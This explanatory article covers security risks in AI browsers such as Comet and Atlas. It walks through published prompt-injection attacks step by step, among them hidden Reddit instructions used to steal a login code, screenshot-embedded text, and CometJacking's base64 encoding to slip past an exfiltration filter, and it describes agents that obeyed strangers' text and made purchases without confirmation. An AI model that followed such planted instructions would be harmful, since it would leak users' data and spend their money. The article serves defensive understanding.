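# Security fears about AI browsers and consumer adoption

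## How an AI browser works and why a web page can give it orders

An AI browser, or agentic browser, is a web browser or browser extension with a built-in language model that can read pages and also click, type and navigate for the user. A user can type one sentence and have the software search a shop, compare prices and fill in a delivery form. Several companies released such products to the public in 2025. That same year, security researchers showed that attackers could take control of them through text on an ordinary web page. Because the software works inside accounts the user is already logged in to, an attacker who controls it may also gain control of those accounts. Whether this danger explains why consumers have made little use of these products is a separate, harder question.

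OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes it as an agent that goes to the web to perform tasks. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT agent put the same ability inside ChatGPT in July 2025. Perplexity, a search company, makes Comet, a complete browser with an assistant in a side panel. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, released in October 2025, is the same kind of browser. Its "agent mode" views pages, clicks links and types text in the user's browser, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic first called Claude for Chrome, is an extension for Google's browser. Gemini in Chrome, Google's own assistant, could only read and answer until late January 2026, when a mode named Auto Browse let it fill in forms.

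### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a coffee grinder for less than £60 and have it sent home. According to OpenAI, Operator adds a screenshot of the current page to the model's context (the text and images the model works from), the model reasons about what to do next, and Operator carries out the choice with a virtual mouse and keyboard. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many agents also read the page's underlying structure, the Document Object Model (DOM).

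The model starts with the request and an empty tab, and first opens a shop's site. The software captures the page that loads and adds it to what the model already has. The model then types "coffee grinder" into the search box, and the software adds the results page too. The model opens a result, reads the description and customer reviews, puts the grinder in the basket and goes to the checkout, where the shop already has the user's address and card on file. The cycle repeats until the order goes through or, according to The Decoder's report on Operator, the agent needs the user to step in.

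A compact notation for this loop comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of shopping agents. Let *x* be the user's request, *o*ₜ what the agent observes at step *t*, and *a*ₜ the action it takes. The agent *A* chooses each action from the whole history so far:

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}, and *a*ₜ = *A*(*h*ₜ).

The user gives the request *x* once, at the beginning, and every *o* comes from the web. By the time the agent reaches the checkout, the user's one sentence sits among thousands of words from the shop, its sellers and reviewers. The agent has no reliable way to treat the user's sentence as an instruction and the rest as information.

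So instead of an opinion, a reviewer can write that assistants handling this order should also add the five-year warranty. The assistant receives that sentence in the same form as the user's own request. Wang and colleagues let their simulated attackers change only reviews, ratings and sellers' product details. Any real customer or merchant can write these, so an attacker needs no technical skill beyond plain English. The assistant may still order the grinder the user wanted, but with a warranty added to the bill. The researchers call this outcome "stealthy parasitism". A user who checks only whether the grinder came will find nothing wrong.

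### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction from its user. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt, even when the request warned at length that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He saw that companies were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string, and he took the name from an older attack that works in a similar way.

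In that older attack, SQL injection, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly written site inserts it into a command that the database runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never runs the text as code. Telephone engineers had reached a similar solution earlier. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that callers could once operate the network by whistling, because control signals and voices shared a line. From the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel.

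Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both slots and that attacks through the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought an equivalent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

The reason is that a model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the preceding ones. On this basis, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database separates commands from stored values, but a model has only the "next token". A developer can put quotation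 marks or labels around the page text, but those are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them. Within a day or so of the first examples, Goodside proposed wrapping the passage in quotation marks inside a fixed format, and another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, defeated this with a passage that contained a fake closing quotation mark and a fake next request.

Developers train models to give the user's words priority, and this has some effect, so a model does not obey every sentence it reads. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, asked several agents to do whatever a test page instructed, Atlas in agent mode did it, while Claude, Comet and Gemini declined. But the test was deliberately naive, and such a refusal is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule. The same model can respond differently to the same text another time, and an attacker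 can keep rephrasing it. David C's forecast that developers may never fully remove the problem is therefore an inference from how present models work, which a different architecture could overturn but a better score on known attacks could not.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, like phishing emails. It attributes the problem to a change in AI conversations, which once involved only a user and a model but now also include text from many outside sources. The comparison with social engineering is only partly fair, because agents remain open to attacks that people would not fall for, as David Kohlbrenner, quoted by the University of Washington, observes. For example, few people would email their bank statement to a stranger because of an instruction in a product review.

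Most prompt injection in 2022 was direct, meaning that the attacker typed into the system itself. That September, a recruitment start-up ran a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president, which embarrassed the company. Indirect prompt injection works through content that the model reads while doing something for a user, such as a web page, an email or an image, and the victim is that user, who typed nothing unusual. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described this attack in February 2023. One of its targets was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge, which already worked partly like an AI browser because it could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. Operator came out almost two years later, so its makers and their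 competitors knew of the attack before they had products to protect.

### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

A misled model can threaten a user's accounts because the browser is logged in to them. After a user signs in, a site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request, and the site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user. This includes requests made by an agent in the same browser. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, notes in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that built-in agents get the same access to data and credentials as the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this with pages that show each user different content. All seven products they tested could read the user's own version, though Atlas in agent mode needed the user to switch on its logged-in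 setting first.

People have long kept a bank's website and an unknown website open side by side without harm because browsers enforce the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of its scheme (http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of one page have different origins. A script on a page from one origin may not read data belonging to another. The policy is meant to stop software from copying data between sites unasked, but users can still copy an account number from the bank and paste it elsewhere.

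An agent falls between these two cases because it is software that moves data the way a person does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, trace the problem to the agent's history *h*ₜ, which still holds what the agent read on the first site when it opens the second. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a discount code in their webmail and then sends it to the grinder shop. Scripts on the shop's page cannot read the mail, but the agent has it in its history. If a review contains an instruction to paste the latest messages into the "question for the seller" box and the agent follows it, the browser treats this as ordinary typing into a form. Syros and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can cause harm without breaking any browser control, because those controls assume a human user who judges whether a permitted action is what they intended.

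Data can also move between sites without an attacker. Many pages display another site's page inside a frame. If a user asks the agent to summarize everything on the screen and write the summary in a text box on the outer page, the agent transfers the framed site's content to the outer site, even though no one intended that.

How far an agent can see over the boundary depends on the product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the following in January and February 2026.

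| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Brings up earlier chats in a new tab | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes, with Auto Browse |
| Claude in Chrome | yes | with permission | no | yes |
| Comet | yes | no | yes | yes, except passwords |
| Copilot in Edge | no | yes | no | no |
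| Leo in Brave | no | with permission | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |

These entries record what each agent did, but the tests often could not show whether an agent lacked an ability or its model declined to use it. The difference matters for security because a cleverer prompt may overcome a refusal but cannot add a missing function. Only Copilot freely read other sites' tabs, contrary to the common picture of agents that watch every open tab, and Copilot could not act on a page. Comet did not read those tabs at all, but near the end of the experiments it could list facts gathered from test pages over many earlier visits, so memory can also carry information between sites.

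Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, for the four products at the top of the table, the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. On Atlas, they completed the full attack using test pages, and a frame from one site obtained the contents of another. For the other three, they found the preconditions but no working injection.

### What an attacker gains

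The consequences of an attack depend on what the system around the model can do. A chatbot that only answers, and reads only what its user enters, gives an outsider few ways to attack. At worst, the user pastes in a stranger's text and gets a bad answer.

An assistant that summarises web pages reads text written by strangers, and Greshake and colleagues describe how an attacker can use that text to manipulate its output. The summary can be false or leave out a source the attacker dislikes. The assistant can also recommend a phishing site as trustworthy, or ask for personal details in its usual confident tone. Nearly all of this harm depends on the user believing or acting on the output, and the user may notice that something is wrong.

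With an agent, that step disappears. David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In a logged-in browser, those tools can read mail, place orders and post under the user's name. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting an old computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib illustrate the difference between an assistant and an agent by comparing a request to summarise what a page says about London flights with a request to book a flight for next Friday. But asking only for a summary doesn't protect the user if the same assistant handles both kinds of request. Their attack on Comet, published by the browser company Brave in August 2025, began with a click on a summarise button.

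*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties that together put a user's data at risk of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The grinder errand has all three. The shop account holds the user's address and past orders, and the webmail is one page away. Strangers write the reviews and product descriptions. The agent can send data out by typing it into any form or, less visibly, by opening a link to the attacker's site that contains the stolen text. The site's server records every link that browsers request, so the attacker can read the text there.

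Willison counted more than a dozen earlier products with this type of flaw, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Operator in February 2025. The makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. That fix is harder to apply to an AI browser, because users want it to open links and submit forms, which can also send data out.

The trifecta also covers only data exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place the attacker can read. An agent can be tricked into buying the unwanted warranty without accessing private data or sending a message out, as long as it reads a stranger's instruction and has permission to buy.

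## The attacks shown on Comet and Atlas, August to November 2025

Before it released Comet in July 2025, Perplexity had evidence that a web page could make the browser act against its user. The company had hired Trail of Bits to test the product, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack that used two web pages. The first contained a fake "user request" that gave the agent permission to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second relied on that permission to make the agent open Gmail and submit the contents of the user's emails to an address the attacker controlled. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Within weeks of the launch, researchers at Brave got into a user's Gmail with a different attack.

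### A Reddit comment and a one-time code

Chaikin and Sahib were comparing other companies' agents with the one Brave was developing. Their demonstration begins on Reddit, where an attacker has posted a comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. Anyone with a Reddit account can post such a comment, so the attacker needs no control over the site. A Comet user only opens the thread and clicks the button that summarises the page.

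Comet sends part of the page, including the covered text, to its model, which treats the instructions as part of its task. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address. It then has to make Perplexity send a login code, but the user is already logged in. The researchers got around this by adding a full stop to the end of the site's domain name. The new address still leads to Perplexity, but a browser treats it as a different host and doesn't send the login cookie, so the site offers a fresh login. The agent enters the email address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.

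The agent then opens Gmail, where the user is also logged in, and reads the code. It posts the email address and the code in a reply to the attacker's comment. The attacker needs only these two things to take over the Perplexity account.

The attack would work only if the attacker used the code before it expired and the user was logged in to the right services. The demonstration targeted an account with a search service. Chaikin and Sahib argue that the same method could reach a bank or a company's internal systems, which is plausible given how the agent works, but they did not demonstrate this, and they report no victims.

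Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and introduced a first fix on 27 July, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. Brave gave notice on 11 August that it would publish, and on 13 August its final test suggested that the flaw was gone. Brave published on 20 August and later added an update, because further testing had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again.

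Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Both companies could be right if Perplexity meant the exact attack in Brave's report and Brave meant variations on it.

### Fake shops and phishing emails

Guardio also tested Comet that August. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes the company as a consumer security vendor. Two of Guardio's three tests used ordinary scams with no hidden instructions. In the first, described in Guardio's *Scamlexity*, the researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. They opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. The agent read the page's code, found the watch and put it in the basket. It then filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. Google Safe Browsing,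 a service that blocks known dangerous sites, was active in the browser but did not flag the shop.

Guardio ran this test several times with different results. Sometimes Comet refused because something seemed wrong, sometimes it stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout, and sometimes it paid. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it did or how many ended in a purchase, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Comet stopped "only occasionally", which implies that it usually paid, but Guardio's description doesn't support that. Guardio also compares the agent's decision to a coin toss, but only as a figure of speech.

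Guardio also did not test people on the same site. It describes the shop as good enough to pass a casual glance and, a few paragraphs later, as obviously fake. The test therefore shows that an agent can fall for a crude scam, but not that agents fall for such scams more often than their users do.

For the second test, the researchers sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. The email linked to a phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. Unlike in the shop test, the user still had a chance to stop. But someone who hasn't seen the sender's address, and who reaches the login page through a trusted assistant, has less reason to be suspicious.

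These two failures differ from the one on Reddit. At the fake shop, Comet was still trying to do what the user had asked, but it was wrong about who ran the shop. On Reddit, it followed a stranger's instructions instead of the user's. The two kinds of failure therefore need different remedies. A model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from page text would ignore the Reddit comment, but it could still buy a watch from a fake Walmart. A good list of fraudulent shops might prevent that purchase, but it wouldn't stop an attack through a comment on a genuine Reddit page.

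In Guardio's third test, the user received a message that claimed to come from a doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asked the agent to deal with it. The link led to a fake captcha, a checkbox that sites use to keep out automated programs. Agents are supposed to hand captchas over to their users, but text that only the agent could read described this one as a special captcha that AI agents were allowed to solve by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. A criminal could have supplied malware instead. Guardio calls this form of indirect prompt injection "PromptFix" and says it works by misleading the model, as a con artist would, rather than by overriding its instructions.

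Guardio's account includes no victims and no disclosure timeline, and it does not mention a fix.

### Text that only the software could read

Brave published its next report, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, on 21 October. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. The researchers suspect that Comet used text recognition software but couldn't confirm this because the browser's code isn't public. A filter that checks only the text in a page's code would miss instructions that exist only as pixels in an image.

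Willison's short commentary, also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, explains what the attack obtained. In the demonstration, the user asked who the author was. The agent instead went to the Perplexity account page, read the user's email address and opened a link to the researchers' site with the address in it. An email address is of modest value, but it was also the first thing the agent collected in the Reddit attack.

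The same report covers Fellou, a smaller AI browser that could be attacked when the user simply asked it to go to a page, because it sent the page's contents to its model even without a request for a summary. Fellou followed visible instructions on the test page to open Gmail, read the title of the latest email and send it to the researchers' site in a link. It had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, so its makers may have protected it against concealed text but trusted visible text. Visible instructions can still go unnoticed, because the agent reads the page before the user does.

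Brave reported the screenshot flaw on 1 October and the Fellou flaw on 20 August. As Willison points out, the report doesn't make clear whether either company fixed its product. It mentions no harm to real users. Brave also held back details of a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, at Opera's request, and released them later.

### CometJacking

LayerX, a browser security company, found a way to attack Comet without putting any text on a web page. Perplexity allows a link to contain a question, and opening the link starts a conversation with the assistant. According to LayerX, an attacker could replace the question with an instruction. Olejnik, a separate researcher, describes the same weakness on his blog, saying that Comet treated the click as if the user had typed the instruction. He also found that invisible page text and image descriptions in shared documents could steer the assistant.

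The link in LayerX's attack also contained a setting named "collection". If an attacker gave it a value that Perplexity did not recognise, the assistant searched its memory of the user and any connected services, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, instead of the web. Perplexity had a check that stopped the assistant from sending sensitive data out directly, so the attackers told the assistant to convert the data to base64 first. Base64 is a standard, easily reversed way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The check did not detect the converted data, and the assistant sent it to the attacker's server.

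The attack required the user to click one link or land on a page that redirected to it. LayerX took email messages in one proof of concept and calendar invitations in another. The attack exposed only data that the assistant could already reach, so a user who had never connected an inbox or asked for help with an email had much less to lose. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, Schneier cited the attack as a reason AIs are not ready to be personal assistants.

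LayerX says it reported the flaw on 27 August and that Perplexity found no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson told TIME that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX did not answer requests for clarification, and that Perplexity later found the problem independently and patched it. The patch is hard to reconcile with a finding of no security impact unless Perplexity had misunderstood the report, as it claims. The spokesperson also said that nobody had ever exploited the flaw, which Perplexity is best placed to know but also has the most reason to claim.

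### Atlas in its first week

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025, its security chief said that prompt injection remained unsolved. Demonstrations of such attacks began the same day. Futurism reported that a researcher who posts as P1njc70r got ChatGPT in Atlas to output words of the researcher's choosing by planting instructions in a Google document. The attack took no data, but it showed that Atlas could follow instructions planted in a document, which a more harmful attack would also require.

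Another user attacked the clipboard, which holds whatever a person last copied. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link when clicked. If Atlas's agent clicked one while working on the page, the link replaced whatever the user had copied. The user might later paste it into the address bar and arrive at a phishing site. The agent only had to click a button for this to work, without reading any hidden instruction. To lose a password, the user would still have to paste the link and then enter the password, and Nolan reports no case in which this happened.

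On 24 October, the security company NeuralTrust published an attack on Atlas's address bar, which also accepts requests to the agent. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, wrote a string that began like a web address but contained a deliberate error and ended with an instruction. When a user pasted it, Atlas could not read it as an address and treated the whole string as the user's request. In the demonstration, the agent opened NeuralTrust's own website. Jordà suggests that an attacker could use the same trick to delete files from Google Drive, but he did not demonstrate this. NeuralTrust published the flaw on the day it found it, so OpenAI had no time to fix it first.

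LayerX then announced what it called the first vulnerability in Atlas, although it said the flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. The attack used cross-site request forgery, a method much older than language models. A malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in, and the site accepts the request because the browser includes the login cookie. LayerX used this to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. The instructions stayed with the account on every device.

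In LayerX's demonstration, a user later asked ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT added a line that fetched more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT also gave a mild, easily missed warning, and the code could do no damage until the user ran it. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, but its announcement does not mention a fix.

The same announcement included a test of how well browsers block ordinary malicious pages. LayerX opened 103 such pages from the open web in Atlas, which stopped six of them, or 5.8%. In the same test, Chrome had stopped 47% and Edge 53%, while Comet and another AI browser, Genspark, had each stopped 7%. A fourth AI browser, Dia, did about as well as Chrome. LayerX concluded that Atlas users were "up to 90%" more exposed. On its own figures, Atlas let through about 80% more pages than Chrome and 100% more than Edge. A comparison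 with the average of the two comes close to 90%. The test did not involve the agent.

### A disputed finding in November

SquareX, another browser security company, published the most contested finding of the period. Its researchers made a malicious extension that imitated one of Comet's built-in extensions, installed it by hand and used it to run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. SquareX said it reported the finding on 4 November and had received no answer when it published. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that the scenario was contrived and called it "fake security research". Its spokesperson argued that the only possible danger was someone persuading a user to load malware manually.

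Perplexity had a point about the installation, because someone who can install software on a victim's computer can often do serious damage without an AI browser. But Comet also gave its built-in extensions unusual power. AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a 2026 commentary, says that an interface in Comet allowed access to the user's computer without explicit permission, and that Perplexity quietly disabled it after the finding became public. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it had taken some measures as a precaution.

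### What the finders had to gain

Nearly everyone who published these attacks had something to sell. Brave makes a rival browser with nearly 100 million users and was developing an agent for Leo, its own assistant. Both of its reports end by promising a safer version. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Leo faces similar security problems. Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his personal site, lists press coverage of his team's work, including TechCrunch, NBC News and CNET. Guardio sells protection against scams, and its report recommends that AI browsers adopt phishing detection and web address checks. LayerX tells companies to start evaluating tools that detect malicious prompts. NeuralTrust invites readers of its findings to book a product demonstration.

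These interests do not make the demonstrations false. Perplexity said it had fixed the first flaw Brave found and the one behind CometJacking, which it would have had no reason to do if the attacks did not work. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* points out that Brave and Guardio gained more by disclosing the flaws than they would have by exploiting them. It adds that only Perplexity's paying customers were at risk in August, because nobody else could use Comet yet.

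The companies' interests are more likely to have affected what they published and how they described it. A company gains publicity only from attacks that work. Brave, LayerX and NeuralTrust each showed that an attack could succeed but didn't report how often it failed. Guardio did mention failures, but wrote in its subtitle that the browsers "Clicked, They Paid, They Failed". The findings are therefore good evidence that these attacks were possible in 2025, but poor evidence of how likely each was to succeed.

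The companies that make AI browsers have the opposite interest. Perplexity paid Trail of Bits for its audit, which was published seven months after Comet's launch with a grateful comment from Perplexity. The audit is useful evidence because even a firm on good terms with Perplexity got the agent to hand over a user's email.

None of the published accounts identifies a real user who lost data or money through these attacks. Few people had Comet in August, and Atlas was only days old when the first demonstrations against it appeared, so criminals had few targets. A victim might also never have found out. In the screenshot attack, the agent sent the data out by opening a link that contained it, and the user could easily have mistaken this for part of the agent's work.

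### Ordinary bugs and a shared weakness

Most of the attacks combine a flaw that a programmer could fix with ordinary code and one that depends on how well the model judges what it reads.

| Demonstration | What ordinary code could close | What would still depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, Comet | the full-stop trick that produced a new login | ignoring instructions in a comment |
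| Screenshot, Comet | very little | ignoring instructions in an image |
| Page visit, Fellou | sending page text to the model when the user only asked to open the page | ignoring the text once the user asks about it |
| CometJacking | running an instruction from a link without asking the user | refusing to disguise private data and send it out |
| Clipboard, Atlas | letting the agent's clicks change what the user has copied | choosing which buttons are safe to click |
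| Address bar, Atlas | treating a faulty address as a request | very little |
| Memory, ChatGPT | accepting a forged request | ignoring harmful notes already in memory |
| Fake shop, Comet | opening shops already known to be fraudulent | recognising a new one |

The address bar attack is close to being purely a software bug. The model received what looked like its user's own words. A browser that refused to turn a broken address into a request, as Jordà recommends, would stop the attack completely. The memory attack also began with a familiar programming error, which web developers have had standard protections against for years. The SquareX finding involves software the attacker has already installed, so it is little evidence about language models.

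Perplexity could end this version of CometJacking by stopping links from starting the agent. But the base64 trick worked because a filter checked for data in a familiar form, and the model could rewrite the data in another. If Perplexity updated the filter to recognise base64, an attacker could ask the model for a different encoding.

In the Reddit comment and screenshot attacks, the main fault lies in the model, which took a stranger's text as an instruction. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib call this a "systemic challenge" for all AI browsers. Comet's history supports them better than any single demonstration. Perplexity closed the gaps that Trail of Bits found before launch, and Brave found another in July. After Perplexity patched that one, Brave found that related attacks still worked. In October, the instructions came in through an image. Each repair blocked a particular route, but the model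 could still take a stranger's content as instructions. Fellou and Atlas, from different companies, had the same basic problem.

Two academics gave Nolan a similar view. George Chalhoub of University College London expected some risk to remain in any system that interprets ordinary language and acts on it. Srini Devadas of MIT said that an assistant needs access to a user's data and privileges to be useful, so tricking the assistant amounts to tricking the user.

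Products that share a weakness can still differ in how vulnerable they are. Fellou resisted some hidden text that might have worked on other browsers, and Comet sometimes refused to pay at the fake shop. The demonstrations included no success rates, so they cannot show how much the products differed.

AI Central traces the attacks to a different common fault, the decision to put an agent inside the user's logged-in accounts. The Reddit attack needed that access, and it also needed the model to follow the comment instead of only writing a summary. Without logged-in accounts, the model would have found no email address to read and no inbox to open. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more of the user's work. Companies and users can reduce this risk immediately by keeping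 the agent out of important accounts, but then it cannot do the errands that need them.

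## What users were told to do, July 2025 to today

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, a month before Brave published its first attack on Comet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a warning about the agent on X the same day. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he wrote that he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet use it for anything high-stakes or with much personal information. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes his advice to give agents "the minimum access required to complete a task".

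Altman gave the example of a user who tells the agent to deal with incoming email and do whatever is needed. A stranger's message could then trick the agent into giving away private data. He cited no test or incident, and said that attackers might succeed "in ways we can't predict". OpenAI would "warn users heavily" and leave them free to decide. The Decoder took this to mean that users would bear the consequences if something went wrong. The entertainment site LADbible also ran the warning, bringing it to readers outside the technology press.

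OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), encouraged more ambitious use. Its suggested requests included a briefing on the client meetings in the user's calendar, which requires private data, and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, which requires a way to pay. It also advised users to disable connectors, which link ChatGPT to apps such as Gmail, whenever a task didn't need them. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask permission before a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and users had to watch while it sent an email.

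ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer, so users had to take over its browser and log in to each site themselves. By default, it had access to few accounts. But it could stay logged in after a task ended, because the virtual browser kept cookies for as long as each site allowed. Anyone following Altman's advice therefore also had to remember to log the agent out.

### Logged-out mode

Atlas brought the agent into the browser that people used for everything else. On launch day, Willison wrote that he wouldn't trust any such product until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating". The next day, 22 October, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend considerable time and money on it. He said OpenAI had tested Atlas extensively and trained the model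 to ignore malicious instructions, but the passages quoted in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) contain no test results.

Stuckey's main advice was about logged-out mode, a setting that lets the agent browse and click but not use the user's credentials. OpenAI recommended it for any task that didn't require action inside the user's accounts. Stuckey thought logged-in mode was most suitable for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He wrote that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review emails and take whatever actions were needed.

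A trusted site can still contain text from people the user has no reason to trust. The Reddit thread in Brave's attack was on the real Reddit, and anyone can email a Gmail user. A supermarket's website may carry reviews by strangers. Stuckey listed biasing an agent's opinion while it shops as one thing attackers might try. His cart example is safer mainly because the user still has to check the cart and pay.

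Stuckey described another protection for sensitive sites, Watch Mode, which pauses the agent if the user leaves the tab where it is working. Willison tried it on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and on an online bank. Both times, Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. This was a quick test by one person, but it suggests users could not count on Watch Mode to appear wherever they expected it.

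Willison praised logged-out mode and already used a similar arrangement with his own coding tools. But he objected to leaving users to decide when logging in was safe, which he called an unfair burden on almost anyone. The security company Zenity Labs made the same criticism. Chalhoub, the UCL academic, told Nolan that most people who download these browsers don't understand what they are sharing, partly because it is so easy to import all their passwords and browsing history from Chrome.

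### Three documents in December 2025

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies, went much further. Its report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* said that chief information security officers, who decide which software a company's staff may use, "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future*. Gartner expected that even understanding the potential risks would take "years, not months".

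Only some of the risks Gartner cited involve an attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have left others in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection and the loss of passwords to phishing sites, but also errors in the agent's reasoning, expensive mistakes such as booking the wrong flight, and the transfer of company data to an outside AI service. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training.

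The recommendation was also less absolute than its title. Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* reports that a company could first assess whether the AI service behind a browser was secure enough for its purposes. According to Information Security Buzz, if a company then allowed the browser, Gartner wanted strict policies, continuous monitoring and a very short list of permitted uses. Organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to block AI browsers for longer.

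Critics doubted that a ban would work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security awareness company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess each service instead. Neither claimed that the browsers were safe. Households that decide against an AI browser have no workforce to police. But they also have no security department to assess the service and monitor its use, so they can hardly follow Gartner's alternative to a ban.

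David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published on 8 December, was for cyber security professionals and didn't mention AI browsers. Its warning that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection still applies to AI browsers, because they use the kind of model the post discusses. PCMag soon made that connection in an article that APH Networks reposted as *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, reporting that Gartner and a UK government agency had both flagged AI browsers as potential threats.

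In the post itself, David C advised developers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks would succeed, and to use ordinary code to limit the damage. He said a language model might be the wrong tool for a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommended giving a model that reads someone's text no more privileges than that person has, a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

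This rule would severely limit an agent on the coffee grinder errand. Once it had read a product review, it could not place the order, because the reviewer has no right to spend the user's money. It could still recommend a grinder and leave the purchase to the user. Users can get roughly the same result by keeping the agent logged out and completing the payment themselves.

On 22 December, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas and conceded that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison implies that people should keep using agents with caution, as they do email despite scams. OpenAI repeated the advice on logged-out mode and added that users who did log in could limit the agent to specific sites. It asked them to check both the action and the information to be shared when reading confirmation requests. It also told them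 to give narrow instructions, because broad requests make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

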